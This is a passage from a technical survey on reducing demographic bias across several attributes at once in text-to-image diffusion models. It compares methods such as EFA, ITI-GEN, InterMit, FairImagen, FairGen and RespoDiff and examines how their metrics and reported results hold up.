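Some methods remove an attribute from the internal state $h$ instead of adding to it:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u$$

This sets the gender component to zero, but it changes the age component by $-0.3\,(h \cdot u)$. If the gender component was 2, the age component falls by 0.6, so neutralising a male state would also make the person look younger.

Another option is to subtract the gender component from the age direction before using it. The result, $v - 0.3u$, no longer affects gender and keeps 95% of the length of $v$. If the cosine between $u$ and $v$ were 0.8, only 60% would remain. However, adding $u$ to change gender still shifts age by 0.3.

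Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *EquiSteer*. Adding a steering vector alone could produce faces with mixed attributes, because the state already carried a signal for another value. *EquiSteer* therefore removes the components along all of an attribute's value directions before adding the chosen value's direction. It uses Gram–Schmidt, which turns overlapping vectors into perpendicular ones, with a small constant for numerical stability. This does not make the original directions independent, so in the two-attribute example, removing the components along both $u$ and $v$ and then adding $v$ would still leave a gender component of 0.3.

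This arithmetic assumes that effects add up, which is only roughly true in a real network. Attention uses a softmax, so giving one token more weight leaves less for the others, and later layers then transform the result. Directions also vary through the network, so Gaintseva and colleagues compute a separate vector for every cross-attention layer and denoising step. In their basic version, they rescale the state to its original length after each addition, so adding one attribute's vector weakens the effect of the others. The cosine matrix is therefore useful for choosing initial strengths, which then need to be checked on generated images.

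### Entanglement-Free Attention

*Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of interference, using the prompt "face of successful man with his house". When earlier debiasing methods changed the man's race, they also changed the house, giving some groups poorer or more dilapidated homes. The paper's method, Entanglement-Free Attention (EFA), tries to change the person and leave the surroundings alone.

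EFA modifies cross-attention in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For a chosen attribute value $a$, such as "female", it adds extra entries:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\left[\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d},\ \text{AP}_a(z)\right]\right)[V, V_a]$$

The extra values $V_a$ come from a separate text prompt for the attribute. A small convolutional network, $\text{AP}_a$, predicts the extra attention scores from the image features $z$. Park and colleagues describe EFA as adding to the keys and values, but it does not match queries with new keys. The attention weights at each position add up to one. If 40% of the attention at a position goes to "female", the words in the original prompt keep only 60% of their former weight there. At a position on the house, almost no attention should go to "female", so the weights should barely change.

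To train EFA for "female", Park and colleagues generated 2,000 images from prompts such as "a female person" and used a segmentation model to mark the people. They then trained the small network in two situations, with all the original weights frozen:

- **The prompt already says "female".** No change is necessary, so the training penalises any attention to the extra values, anywhere in the image.
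- **The prompt says "male", but the noisy image shows a woman.** EFA must help the model to predict the noise correctly within the person's outline, which means overriding the word "male". A penalty applies to attention outside the outline.

EFA acts only in layers that work on a 16 by 16 grid, which represent broad meaning more than fine detail. At generation time, it picks an attribute value at random with equal probabilities and doesn't need an outline of the person.

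To balance several attributes together, EFA learns one set of extra scores for each group, using 1,000 training images per group. Because it learns each combination directly, it does not rely on the effects of "female", "Indian" and "old" adding up. The training set therefore grows with the number of groups, from 16,000 images for 16 groups (two genders, four races and two ages) to 144,000 for 144 groups.

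Park and colleagues measured imbalance as the largest deviation of any group from its equal share, divided by the largest possible deviation. They then generated each image with and without EFA from the same starting noise. To measure unwanted change, they cut out the person and compared the rest of the two pictures pixel by pixel. The result is a PSNR in decibels, where higher means more similar. They also compared whole images with DINO, a vision model whose similarity score is 1 for identical pictures. These are the results for 36 occupations with simple prompts:

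| Balanced together | Groups | Imbalance before | Imbalance with EFA | PSNR outside the person | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 32.5 | 0.92 |
| Race | 4 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 30.9 | 0.94 |
| Gender and race | 8 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 25.6 | 0.85 |
| Gender, race and age | 16 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 24.7 | 0.84 |

Adding attributes hardly affects the balance, but it makes EFA worse at preserving the background. Its score fell from 32.5 decibels when correcting gender alone to 24.7 with three attributes, which corresponds to about six times the squared pixel error. EFA with three attributes still preserved the background better than any of the four competing methods did when correcting gender alone, the best of which scored 22.6. Training without the outlines lowered EFA's gender-only score to 29.3, and leaving out the penalty for unnecessary changes lowered it to 27.8.

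With 160 images per occupation, independent draws from eight equally likely groups would give an average imbalance score of about 0.05, so a score of 0.03 suggests that the sampled attributes were spread more evenly than chance. With 16 groups, a completely missing group adds only 0.067 to the largest deviation. So EFA's average score of 0.08 for all three attributes, on prompts that also named a setting such as a hospital, does not rule out missing groups.

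Another concern is that Park and colleagues used CLIP to label gender and race, with almost the same wording for race ("a Black-race person") as in EFA's training prompts. Because Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder also comes from CLIP, EFA might be especially good at producing what CLIP associates with those words, and CLIP's race labels are often wrong.

PSNR falls with any change to the house, including a new window or a different shade of brick. It does not measure whether Black men are shown with poorer houses than White men. That would require comparing the houses across races, for example by having people judge their condition without seeing the owners.

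EFA's main gap in handling interference between demographic attributes is that the outline separates the person from the background but not race from gender or age. If most of the training images for "a Black-race person" show young men, EFA can learn youth and masculinity along with race, since all three lie inside the outline. Park and colleagues do not report how correcting race alone changed the gender split. The joint version avoids part of this problem by naming every attribute, if the original model draws each named combination correctly.

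### Tracing attributes through the layers

EFA needs separate cross-attention layers, which newer transformer models lack. Chen and colleagues looked for the layers that matter in two such models, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, before building their steering method, FairFlow. Their technique, causal tracing, works as follows:

1. They generate two images from the same starting noise, with prompts that name the same occupation but differ in gender or race.
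2. They run the source prompt again and replace the output of one layer with that layer's output from the target run. They replace only the image tokens, and only during the first 30% of the denoising time.
3. They measure how similar the result looks to the target image, using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance. The closer the match, the higher the layer's score.

The highest scores occurred at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 of FLUX.1-dev, which has 57 layers, and at layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has 24. Chen and colleagues call these layers "semantic binding hubs". They infer from the attention patterns that the early hubs set up the picture's rough structure. Layer 18 in FLUX.1-dev and layer 3 in Stable Diffusion 3 transfer the most information from the attribute word into the image, and the late hubs spread it across the picture. Layer 26 in FLUX.1-dev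 showed little attention activity, and its role remains a guess.

Steering can be used to check these locations. In Stable Diffusion 3, steering at the hubs raised the fairness score $F$ for gender and race combined from 0.156 to 0.494, while steering at randomly chosen layers raised it to 0.398, about 70% of the hubs' gain. The random set may have included some hubs, since one or two would be expected on average if it also had six layers. Some layers clearly matter more than others, but demographic information does not seem confined to a few.

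### Text and image features reinforce each other

Chen and colleagues then tracked the text features in Stable Diffusion 3. For each occupation, they ran three prompts from the same starting noise: a neutral one, one with the stereotypical attribute and one with the opposite attribute. Early in generation, the neutral prompt's text features moved closer to those of the stereotypical prompt and stayed there. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a loop in which the emerging image shifts the text features, which then strengthen the stereotype in the image.

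The drift in the text features does not by itself prove that the image influences them. The text encoder may already place "nurse" nearer to "female", and the layers could bring out that association without the image. In a second, more convincing experiment, Chen and colleagues steered only the image tokens, and the text features moved towards the opposite attribute. This shows that the image can influence the text, but not how much of the original drift it causes. Blocking the text tokens' attention to the image tokens and checking whether the drift remains would answer that.

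Whether a correction made only to the text persists depends on the model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 leaves a corrected text vector unchanged, but the layers of Stable Diffusion 3 can shift the text representation back towards the stereotype. This may help to explain why FairImagen, Fu and colleagues' method for editing the prompt's vectors, raised $F$ for gender only from 0.113 to 0.173 in Chen and colleagues' test.

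Text alone can still have a large effect. Adding instructions that name a group raised the same score to 0.648, above FairFlow's 0.597, but greatly reduced image quality. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against making a prompt neutral than against naming an attribute, because a named attribute gives the text a definite starting point that the image would have to overcome.

This evidence does not show that gender and race interfere with each other. Chen and colleagues averaged the layer scores for the two attributes, so the published profiles cannot show whether both depend on the same layers, and they did not trace age. LPIPS compares whole images, so a layer that controls pose or background can also score highly. Knowing which layers each attribute uses would not settle the question either, because two attributes can have perpendicular directions within the same layer, and attributes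 in different layers can still interfere when later layers mix the outputs of earlier ones. A direct test would transfer only gender at a single layer and have people label race and age in the resulting images.

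## Prompt and token methods with several attributes

The simplest way to balance several attributes is to pick a group at random for each image and write it into the prompt. Given "a photo of a doctor", a program draws one of the 24 combinations of gender, race and age from the target joint distribution and sends the model a prompt such as "a photo of an older Black woman working as a doctor". The method needs no training and works on any model that accepts text. The target can be any joint distribution, including one with correlated attributes. Going from 24 groups to 144 adds a few words to each prompt but doesn't change how long an image takes to generate.

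Fu and colleagues used prompts that name the attributes as a baseline on Stable Diffusion 3, dividing the images for each occupation evenly among the groups. Naming only a gender raised the score $F$ for gender from 0.167 to 0.732. When the prompts named both gender and race, the gender score was only slightly lower, at 0.69, and the race score was 0.478, slightly higher than the 0.444 from naming race alone. Fu and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound because they consider writing such prompts by hand too laborious for practical use. That seems too pessimistic for occupation prompts, which a template can generate.

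### When the model ignores the words

The method only controls the prompts. If $q_i$ is the share of prompts that name group $i$, and $M_{ji}$ is the probability that such a prompt produces someone from group $j$, the share of group $j$ in the images is

$$p_j = \sum_i M_{ji}\,q_i.$$

The images match the target if the model always draws the group named in the prompt. If it draws an old person for only 60% of the prompts that ask for one, and a young person for all other prompts, then asking for old people in half of the prompts makes 30% of the people look old. Asking for them in 83% of the prompts would restore the balance, but changing the share of prompts cannot help with a group that the model never draws. Measuring $M$ also takes more images as the number of groups grows. At 20 test images per group, 24 groups need 480 images and 144 groups need 2,880.

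A prompt that specifies more attributes gives the model more chances to get one wrong. If the model renders each attribute correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets every attribute right in 86% of images for a prompt with three attributes and 77% for a prompt with five.

Luo and colleagues measured the share of images that matched the attributes stated in prompts such as "a male nurse". All eight models did well on sex and worse on age. PixArt-Σ had the best overall score. Three accelerated versions of SDXL matched the prompts less reliably than SDXL, so switching to a faster model may make the images somewhat less balanced.

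Every model had trouble with prompts about two people, such as the East Asian husband and White wife described earlier. Couples are much harder for this method because 24 groups per person make 576 ordered pairs, and the model must also attach each word to the right person. Luo and colleagues suspect the training data contain too few pictures of diverse couples and families.

Age was also the weak point in the test by Fu and colleagues. Writing one of three age bands into the prompts raised $F$ for age only from 0.165 to 0.21. If one band is over-represented for each occupation, that rise means its average share fell from about 89% to 86%. The classifier may have missed some of the change, but it could detect at least some variation in age, because other methods scored up to 0.45 with it.

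Naming the whole group in a prompt makes unintended shifts in its defining attributes less likely. Adding only "South Asian" to "tennis player" made most of the players male, but also adding "woman" makes that shift less likely. Attributes the prompt doesn't specify, such as clothing or body type, can still change.

### Rewriting prompts with a language model

A template works for "a photo of a nurse" but not for "two surgeons argue while a nurse takes notes", where the attributes have to go in several places. PreciseDebias, one of the methods that Luo and colleagues evaluated, uses a language model to rewrite the prompt with demographic details. A language model can fit these details into the sentence without changing anything the user has already stated. It is less suited to choosing the group, since *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* found language models unreliable at random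 sampling. A safer design would choose the group with a random number generator and use the language model only to write the sentence.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PreciseDebias raised the benchmark's score for neutral prompts from 86.64 to 93.44, halving the shortfall from a perfect score from 13.4 points to 6.6. The gain is larger than it looks because the score cannot fall below 50: it rescales a cosine between the generated shares and real population shares, and shares are never negative. However, the score averages separate results for sex, race and age, so it does not show whether combinations of these attributes improved.

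### How ITI-GEN learns tokens from pictures

Some attribute values are hard to put into words. There are no everyday names for six evenly spaced skin tones, and "without glasses" tends to produce glasses, because the prompt contains the word. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ITI-GEN*, replace the words with tokens learned from example pictures. The method works as follows:

1. For each attribute, the developer collects reference images of every value, 25 per value by default. The pictures for age need only age labels, and they can come from a different collection than the pictures for gender.
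2. Each value gets three soft tokens of 768 numbers each, all starting at zero.
3. To describe a group, ITI-GEN adds up the tokens of its values and puts the result after the prompt. An older Black woman gets the tokens for "older" plus those for "Black" plus those for "woman". The sum is still three tokens long, however many attributes it includes.
4. CLIP's image encoder turns the reference pictures into vectors. The average for old people minus the average for young people gives an image direction for age.
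5. CLIP's text encoder does the same for the prompts. ITI-GEN averages over all groups that contain "old", does the same for "young", and subtracts. Training adjusts the age tokens until this text direction points the same way as the image direction.
6. A penalty applies if the extended prompt drifts too far from the original, that is, if the cosine between their text vectors falls below 0.8.

Training alternates between attributes, updating one attribute's tokens while the other tokens stay fixed. At generation time, the program draws a group and appends its summed tokens.

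Zhang and colleagues found that tokens trained to resemble the reference pictures picked up everything visible in them and sometimes ruined the generated images. Matching directions instead helps avoid this, because subtracting one set's average from the other's removes whatever the two sets of pictures have in common.

Storage grows with the number of attribute values. The nine values of gender, race and age take 20,736 numbers, while separate tokens for each of the 24 groups would take 55,296. With body type and disability added, the 14 values take 32,256 numbers, while separate tokens for the 144 groups would take 331,776. The number of reference images also grows with the number of values, from 225 to 350 at 25 per value. Training runs only CLIP, not the image generator, so a single attribute takes about five minutes.

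Training time, however, grows exponentially with the number of attributes, as Gallo Fernández, Matișan and colleagues (2024) found in *Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"*. Step 5 averages over every group that contains a given value, so the text encoder has to process all the combinations. A random sample of combinations at each training step would probably be enough to estimate the averages, but the published code goes through all of them.

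### Does ITI-GEN work for more than three attributes?

Zhang and colleagues report good results with ITI-GEN for up to four binary attributes, but Shukla and colleagues describe it as limited beyond three and had to override the limit for their own experiments. Gallo Fernández and colleagues checked the method most directly by repeating the original test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the prompt "a headshot of a person".

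Both studies measure imbalance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln(K p_i)$$

$D$ is 0 when all $K$ groups are equally common and $\ln K$ when everyone belongs to one group. $K e^{-D}$ is easier to interpret, because it gives the number of equally common groups that would be as varied as the actual images. The table shows this number for both studies. "Words" means that the prompt names the group in plain language.

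| Attributes | Groups | Unmodified (Zhang) | Words (Zhang) | ITI-GEN (Zhang) | Words (repeat) | ITI-GEN (repeat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, age | 4 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Gender, age, glasses | 8 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Gender, age, glasses, smile | 16 | 3.9 | 9.9 | 14.6 | 15.5 | 11.2 |

In the repeat experiment, ITI-GEN reached 95% of the possible variety with two attributes, 68% with three and 70% with four. Variety dropped when glasses were added as the third attribute but did not drop further with the fourth, so the results do not point to a fixed limit of three. Counting attributes is also misleading, because four binary attributes make only 16 groups, fewer than the 24 from gender, race and age.

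The size of the drop is uncertain because Gallo Fernández and colleagues labelled these images with CLIP, which they had found unreliable. In a test on moustaches alone, CLIP's labels split about 86 to 14, while human labels for the same images split exactly 50 to 50. Zhang and colleagues also used CLIP, but switched to other classifiers and human checks where they expected it to fail. Still, Gallo Fernández and colleagues could see the problem in the images, where old and young people looked almost the same and many people lacked the glasses they should have had.

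Plain-word prompts were nearly perfect for gender and age in both studies. The age results on Stable Diffusion 3 were poor by comparison, but that test used three age bands instead of two and occupations instead of headshots. In the original results, ITI-GEN outperformed plain-word prompts only when glasses were added, which suggests that much of its advantage came from the difficulty of expressing "without" in a prompt.

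Gallo Fernández and colleagues solved that difficulty with a negative prompt. Replacing the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with "eyeglasses" pushes the image away from glasses at each step. With this change, words scored 4.0, 8.0 and 16.0 in the three tests, without any training. But negative prompts gave the worst possible score for the attribute "no beard", apparently because the images were either all bearded or all beardless.

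Comparisons of image quality between words and tokens gave mixed results. ITI-GEN had the better automatic score, which measures how closely generated images resemble a collection of real photographs. But people comparing images side by side preferred the ones made from words with negative prompts 56.6% of the time. Gallo Fernández and colleagues suggest that ITI-GEN scored better because its training pictures resemble the photographs used for scoring.

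Learned tokens remain useful for attributes like skin tone. They also combine well with ordinary words. The divergence was close to zero with learned tokens for age and skin tone and ordinary words for glasses.

### Balanced baldness without bald women

A more serious problem with ITI-GEN comes from its reference pictures. When Gallo Fernández and colleagues trained it on baldness, human labelers judged almost exactly half of the generated people to be bald. But in their examples, all the bald people were men and all the others were women, so both attributes looked balanced even though there were no bald women. Even when ITI-GEN was asked for gender and baldness together, its tokens for "bald" and "woman" did not produce a bald woman, whereas a text prompt combined with a negative prompt did.

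Most of the bald people in the reference pictures were men, so the direction for baldness probably included gender, as can also happen with steering directions. To test this explanation, Gallo Fernández and colleagues trained tokens for glasses on three sets of pictures:

- **Men and women both with and without glasses.** ITI-GEN drew all four combinations of gender and glasses correctly.
- **Men with glasses and women without.** The tokens learned gender instead, and requests for women with glasses produced men.
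- **Men only, with and without glasses.** ITI-GEN again drew all four combinations, including women with glasses.

The men-only result shows that the reference pictures can be unbalanced on gender as long as the sets with and without glasses have the same gender mix, because gender then cancels out in the subtraction. Matching the sets is much easier than collecting pictures of every group, but somebody still has to check the other attributes in each set.

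The training objective is another weakness because it matches averages over all groups that share an attribute value, such as "old". A large change in some groups can therefore offset a small change in others. The objective does not require "old" to work equally well for Black women and White men.

ITI-GEN also transferred poorly to a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3. When Fu and colleagues used ITI-GEN to correct gender and race together, $F$ rose from 0.163 to 0.32 for gender and from 0.193 to 0.235 for race.

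### InterMit and the order of corrections

ITI-GEN and group sampling treat all chosen attributes alike. InterMit, from Shukla and colleagues, corrects one attribute at a time and tries to exploit helpful spillovers. It starts from a matrix $S$ of Intersectional Sensitivity scores, where $S_{ij}$ estimates how much closer attribute $j$ would move to its target if the method corrected attribute $i$. With the user's priority weights $p_j$, InterMit repeats these steps:

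1. It computes the bias total $\tau = \sum_j p_j w_j$, where $w_j$ is the distance of attribute $j$ from its target (0 to 1). If $\tau$ is below 0.35, it stops.
2. For every attribute $i$, it computes the expected benefit $\gamma_i = \sum_j p_j S_{ij}$ and picks the attribute with the highest value.
3. It corrects that attribute, generates new images and updates the matrix.

The correction can be any method that works on one attribute at a time. Shukla and colleagues reworded the prompt. To correct the setting and then the clothing of nurses, they replaced one prompt with an indoor and an outdoor version, then split each into versions with formal and informal clothes.

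In one published example, apparently nurses in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the user gave equal weight to body type, setting and clothing. The bias total started at 0.98, so nearly all the images showed the same body type, setting and style of dress. Correcting body type reduced the total to 0.50. Body type had a third of the weight, so it contributed at most 0.33 of that drop, and at least 0.15 came from setting or clothing. Correcting the setting then reduced the total to 0.19, partly because clothing also varied more, and InterMit stopped without correcting clothing directly.

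InterMit can also correct attributes that the user never listed. For accountants, a user put 65% of the weight on gender and the rest on clothing and setting, but the method corrected clothing, ethnicity and emotion. Even so, the weighted bias total ended at 0.25, which means the gender split could be no worse than 69 to 31. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from spillover, where correcting one attribute also changes the balance of another.

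Shukla and colleagues compared InterMit with ITI-GEN on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 26 occupations with two to five randomly chosen attributes each. The average bias total was 0.33 for InterMit and 0.52 for ITI-GEN. InterMit corrected an average of 2.38 attributes per occupation, while ITI-GEN corrected all 3.15. InterMit's images also had better quality scores, and 99% of them contained a person, compared with 92.8% for ITI-GEN.

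This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the order, because the two methods also correct attributes differently. InterMit used words, and ITI-GEN used learned tokens, often for more attributes than it was designed for. A fairer baseline would be to write all the attributes (3.15 on average) into the prompt without InterMit. That would take no training, whereas InterMit's first matrix for eight attributes takes 1,296 images per occupation. Saving a correction matters more if each one requires retraining a model.

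With InterMit's word-based corrections, the number of prompts also multiplies with each added attribute. For doctors in Stable Diffusion 3.5, it corrected ethnicity, age, disability, gender and body type, which makes 6 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 432 prompts. Using each prompt equally often takes at least 432 images. Drawing prompts at random avoids this minimum but increases chance variation.

The threshold of 0.35 can leave even more imbalance uncorrected with three equally weighted attributes than with two. If two of the three are perfectly balanced, InterMit can stop even when everyone has the same value for the third. For lawyers, where the user weighted emotion and gender equally, InterMit corrected only emotion and stopped at 0.33. A gender split as uneven as 83 to 17 could account for that score by itself. Requiring every attribute to be below the threshold would prevent such cases but take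 more corrections.

Correcting every attribute sometimes isn't enough. For chefs, InterMit added both emotion and disability to the prompts, and the total was still 0.69. The image model probably didn't follow the prompts reliably, which correcting the attributes in a better order can't fix.

### FairImagen and the removal of demographic information

FairImagen, the prompt-editing method of Fu and colleagues, first encodes a set of training prompts with known groups, such as "a lady playing computer", and computes the average vector for each group. It then looks for a smaller space, described by a matrix $P$ with perpendicular columns of length 1, that minimises

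$$-\text{Tr}(P^\top \Sigma P) + \lambda\,\lVert BP \rVert^2.$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how the prompt vectors vary, and the rows of $B$ represent the groups. The first term preserves as much variation as possible, so that "nurse" and "engineer" stay distinct. The second penalises any remaining differences between the groups, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. When generating an image, FairImagen replaces each prompt vector $E$ with its projection $PP^\top E$.

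Projection alone tends to produce overly neutral people. FairImagen therefore adds a random push along the direction from the overall average to one group's average, with a strength drawn from that group's training prompts. In a comparison of noise types, this push gave an $F$ of 0.455 for gender, while noise in random directions gave 0.167. Most of the benefit seems to come from adding group information back, which makes FairImagen more similar to group sampling than one would expect from a method that removes information.

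Fu and colleagues tried three ways to handle gender and race together:

| Method | $F$ for gender | $F$ for race |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| One projection for separate gender and race labels | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Gender projection, then race projection | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| One projection for all gender–race groups | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Group written into the prompt | 0.65 | 0.48 |

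FairImagen uses the projection for all groups. With two genders and five races, the ten group averages can differ along up to nine directions. Labelling gender and race separately covers only five, one for gender and four for race, and misses differences specific to a combination. With 24 groups there are up to 23 directions to remove, and with 144 up to 143, so adding attributes leaves fewer directions to represent the rest of the prompt. Each group also needs enough training prompts for a reliable average.

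In the main test, on 100 occupations, FairImagen had an $F$ of 0.537 for gender and 0.32 for race when it corrected both together, compared with 0.56 and 0.389 when it corrected each alone. Fu and colleagues scored the two attributes separately in this setting, so the results don't show how evenly the images covered the ten groups. FairImagen did better on age than the method using words, with 0.412 compared with 0.21.

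The joint correction also affects the rest of the picture. For the prompt "Generate a photo of a face of a CEO", correcting gender alone kept the images visually coherent, while correcting gender and race together produced a wider range of people but made backgrounds and style inconsistent across images. Fu and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to stronger noise. The group averages probably also contribute. If the training prompts for one group mention phones more often than those for another, a push towards that group also adds a trace of phones, and splitting the prompts among ten groups makes these accidental associations more common.

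The problem barely affects the average scores. With the joint correction, the match between image and prompt fell from 0.785 to 0.753 and image quality from 0.574 to 0.544, about as low as with either correction alone. Both scores are calculated for each image separately, so they can't show whether the background changes with the person's race across a set of portraits.

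## Guidance and steering methods with several attributes

Guidance and steering methods keep the prompt neutral and change the noise prediction or the network's internal state during denoising, whereas prompt methods act before denoising begins. Most guidance and steering methods sample a group for each image, as group sampling does for prompts, and then push the image towards that group. A few push a whole batch of images until its group shares match the target, without assigning a group to each image in advance.

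Sampling a target group for each image only helps if the method succeeds in steering the image toward that group. With several attributes, the steering for each one acts on the same partly denoised image. Each added attribute also requires another guidance term to compute at every step, another set of directions to prepare or, for the batch methods, a larger batch.

### Fair Diffusion and its extra guidance terms

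This line of work starts with Fair Diffusion, which Friedrich and colleagues published in 2023. Sreelatha, Nag and colleagues (2025), in *RespoDiff*, describe it as an extension of guidance that directs the image towards some concepts and away from others. In simplified form, let $a_k$ be the value drawn for attribute $k$ and $b_k$ the value to avoid. The noise prediction is then

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)] + \sum_k s_k\,[\epsilon(a_k) - \epsilon(b_k)].$$

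Ordinary guidance runs the network twice per step. A separate guidance term for each attribute adds two more runs, so gender, race and age together bring the total to eight. A single term for the whole group, such as "older Black woman" minus "person", would need only two extra runs however many attributes it named, but it would depend on the model having learned that combination.

Researchers classify this method differently. Sreelatha and colleagues treat it as guidance, Chen and colleagues list it under prompt methods, and Gaintseva and colleagues group it with fine-tuning. The classification affects how to interpret one of Chen and colleagues' results. They say they tested the method's strategy of appending instructions, yet their version added 6.0 seconds of running time on Stable Diffusion 3. Adding a few words to a prompt would take almost no extra time, so the program probably computed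 extra predictions. This baseline raised $F$ for gender to 0.648, but if it used extra guidance terms, that score is weak evidence of what prompt text can do alone.

When the same baseline corrected gender and race together, $F$ for the combinations rose from 0.156 to 0.452, while an automatic image quality score fell from 0.749 to 0.504. Correcting either attribute alone lowered quality as much, so adding the second attribute did not cause the drop. On FLUX.1-dev the quality score held up, but $F$ reached only 0.244 for gender and 0.323 for the combinations. FLUX.1-dev normally runs without classifier-free guidance, which may explain part of the difference.

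A fixed guidance strength also works better for some prompts than others. In Gaintseva and colleagues' figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5, Fair Diffusion overshot for "pilot", producing 74% women, but barely changed the gender balance for "nurse", producing only 16% men.

### FairGen: paying for guidance during training

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FairGen*, moved most of the cost from generation to training. They attach a small adapter to every cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion 2.1, with one adapter for each attribute value. It consists of two vectors, $p$ and $q$, and changes a layer's output from $Wx$ to

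$$Wx + (q^\top x)\,p,$$

which is LoRA with a rank of one. The original weights stay frozen. At generation time the program draws a value, attaches the matching adapter and runs the model at its usual speed.

The training needs no labelled pictures. For a neutral prompt $g$, such as "CEO", and an attribute value $d$, such as "female", the frozen model supplies its own target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon(g) + \eta\,[\epsilon(d) - \epsilon(g)].$$

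The adapter is trained to make the model's prediction for "CEO" match this mixture. Jiang and colleagues call the resulting directions "self-discovered", although a person still has to list the attributes and name their values. The method only removes the need for pictures and their labels.

The value of $\eta$ determines how much of the occupation remains in the target. Jiang and colleagues report it as 0.3 in their main text and 1 in their supplement. At 0.3, the target is 70% "CEO" and 30% "female". At 1, the two "CEO" terms cancel and the adapter learns to draw a woman with no reference to the job. They also allow training with an empty prompt instead of an occupation, in which case a value of 1 would do less harm.

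For several attributes, they add a penalty that keeps each new adapter's vectors perpendicular to those of earlier attributes. This directly addresses the overlap in the cosine example. Their score is the distance between the target shares and the average probabilities from an attribute classifier, so lower is better. When gender and race were corrected together, the score fell from 0.214 to 0.047 with the penalty and to 0.143 without it. Similarity to the prompt was also higher with the penalty (0.36 versus 0.29).

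That looks like good evidence for separating the directions, but the supplement makes it less clear. It states that adapters train independently, even though the penalty requires the earlier ones, and that strict perpendicularity isn't essential for strong debiasing.

Jiang and colleagues went on to four attributes: two genders, four races, three ages and three body types. These make 72 groups but need only 12 adapters, at up to half an hour of training each. The scores hardly changed as attributes were added:

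| Attributes corrected | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.041 |
| Gender, race | 0.042 |
| Gender, race, age | 0.044 |
| Gender, race, age, body type | 0.045 |

This would be the best scaling result for any method in this section if it were clear how the score was calculated. For the rows with several attributes, Jiang and colleagues don't say whether they measured the distance over all groups or averaged it over the attributes, and the other tables don't show which. Correcting gender alone scores 0.041 here but 0.003 in their main comparison.

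The figures for the unmodified model are no easier to reconcile. It scored 0.424 on gender and 0.384 on race. Each gender's deviation is spread over four of the eight combined groups, and each race's over two, so the distance over all eight must be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.424^2}{4} + \frac{0.384^2}{2}} \approx 0.34.$$

The joint test gives 0.214, which doesn't match the average of the two separate scores, 0.40, either. The joint test must have used different images or a different formula, so its score of 0.047 can be compared only with other scores from that test.

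The gender score of 0.003 is also suspicious because it is so low. Jiang and colleagues generated 100 images per occupation. If they scored each occupation separately, random draws from a perfectly balanced model would average about 0.056. A score of 0.003 is plausible only if they pooled all the occupations or assigned the genders in equal numbers. Pooling would hide bias within occupations, since an excess of male mechanics would offset an excess of female nurses.

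Another weakness of the score is that it averages probabilities instead of counting labels. A set of androgynous faces that the classifier rates as 50% male would therefore appear perfectly balanced.

### RespoDiff and the strength of each push

Sreelatha and colleagues ran into interference when they combined two corrections, and they published the numbers before and after a simple repair. Their method, RespoDiff, adds vectors to the bottleneck of the U-Net, the internal state at its coarsest grid. Each attribute value has two:

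- **A concept vector.** Training runs the model on "a person" up to a random step, then asks the original model what noise it would predict for "a woman". The vector learns to produce that prediction from the prompt "a person".
- **A restraining vector.** It pulls the result back towards what the unmodified model would have drawn for "a person", so that less of the picture changes.

The restraint costs some balance. With the concept vector alone, the gender imbalance was 0.12, and adding the restraining vector at its normal weight raised it to 0.14. At eight times that weight it was 0.29. (This is the measure that Park and colleagues used for EFA, the largest deviation from an equal share as a fraction of the largest possible deviation.)

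To correct two attributes, the program draws a value for each and adds both sets of vectors, with no further training. Sreelatha and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 36 professions:

| Correction | Gender imbalance | Race imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| One attribute alone | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Both, at full strength | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Both, gender at 1.1 and race at 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

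Adding the race vectors moved the average gender split from 57–43 to 60–40. With 5,400 test images, or 150 per profession, the average has a sampling error of about 0.01, so the 0.06 increase in the gap between the gender shares is probably real. Race balance was slightly better than when race was corrected alone. Sreelatha and colleagues suggest that the attribute with the larger vector dominates, which fits the small gain for race and the larger loss for gender. Making the gender correction 10% stronger and the race correction 10% weaker almost restored the results of correcting each attribute separately.

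The interference between gender and race was therefore mild and easy to repair by adjusting the strengths. This becomes harder with more attributes, since trying five strengths for each of four attributes makes 625 combinations. Sreelatha and colleagues don't mention using a separate set of professions to choose the strengths, so the scores after the repair may slightly overstate how well it works. They also scored gender and race separately, so the scores don't show whether, for example, Black women were as common as White women.

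Even correcting for gender alone worked poorly for some professions. Images of construction workers went from entirely one gender to about 90–10, while images of doctors came out almost even. The same vectors are applied to every profession, so increasing their strength to balance construction workers would skew images that were already balanced.

RespoDiff also depends on a bottleneck, which newer models such as FLUX lack. On a small version of FLUX, Sreelatha and colleagues applied the vectors to the text representation instead. The gender imbalance fell from 0.71 to 0.27, but they did not test two attributes together on this model.

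### One FairFlow step

Chen and colleagues built FairFlow for transformers of this kind. It steers only at the layers that their tracing experiment picked out, four in FLUX.1-dev and six in Stable Diffusion 3. With a prompt such as "a photo of a face of a nurse", an image goes through the following steps:

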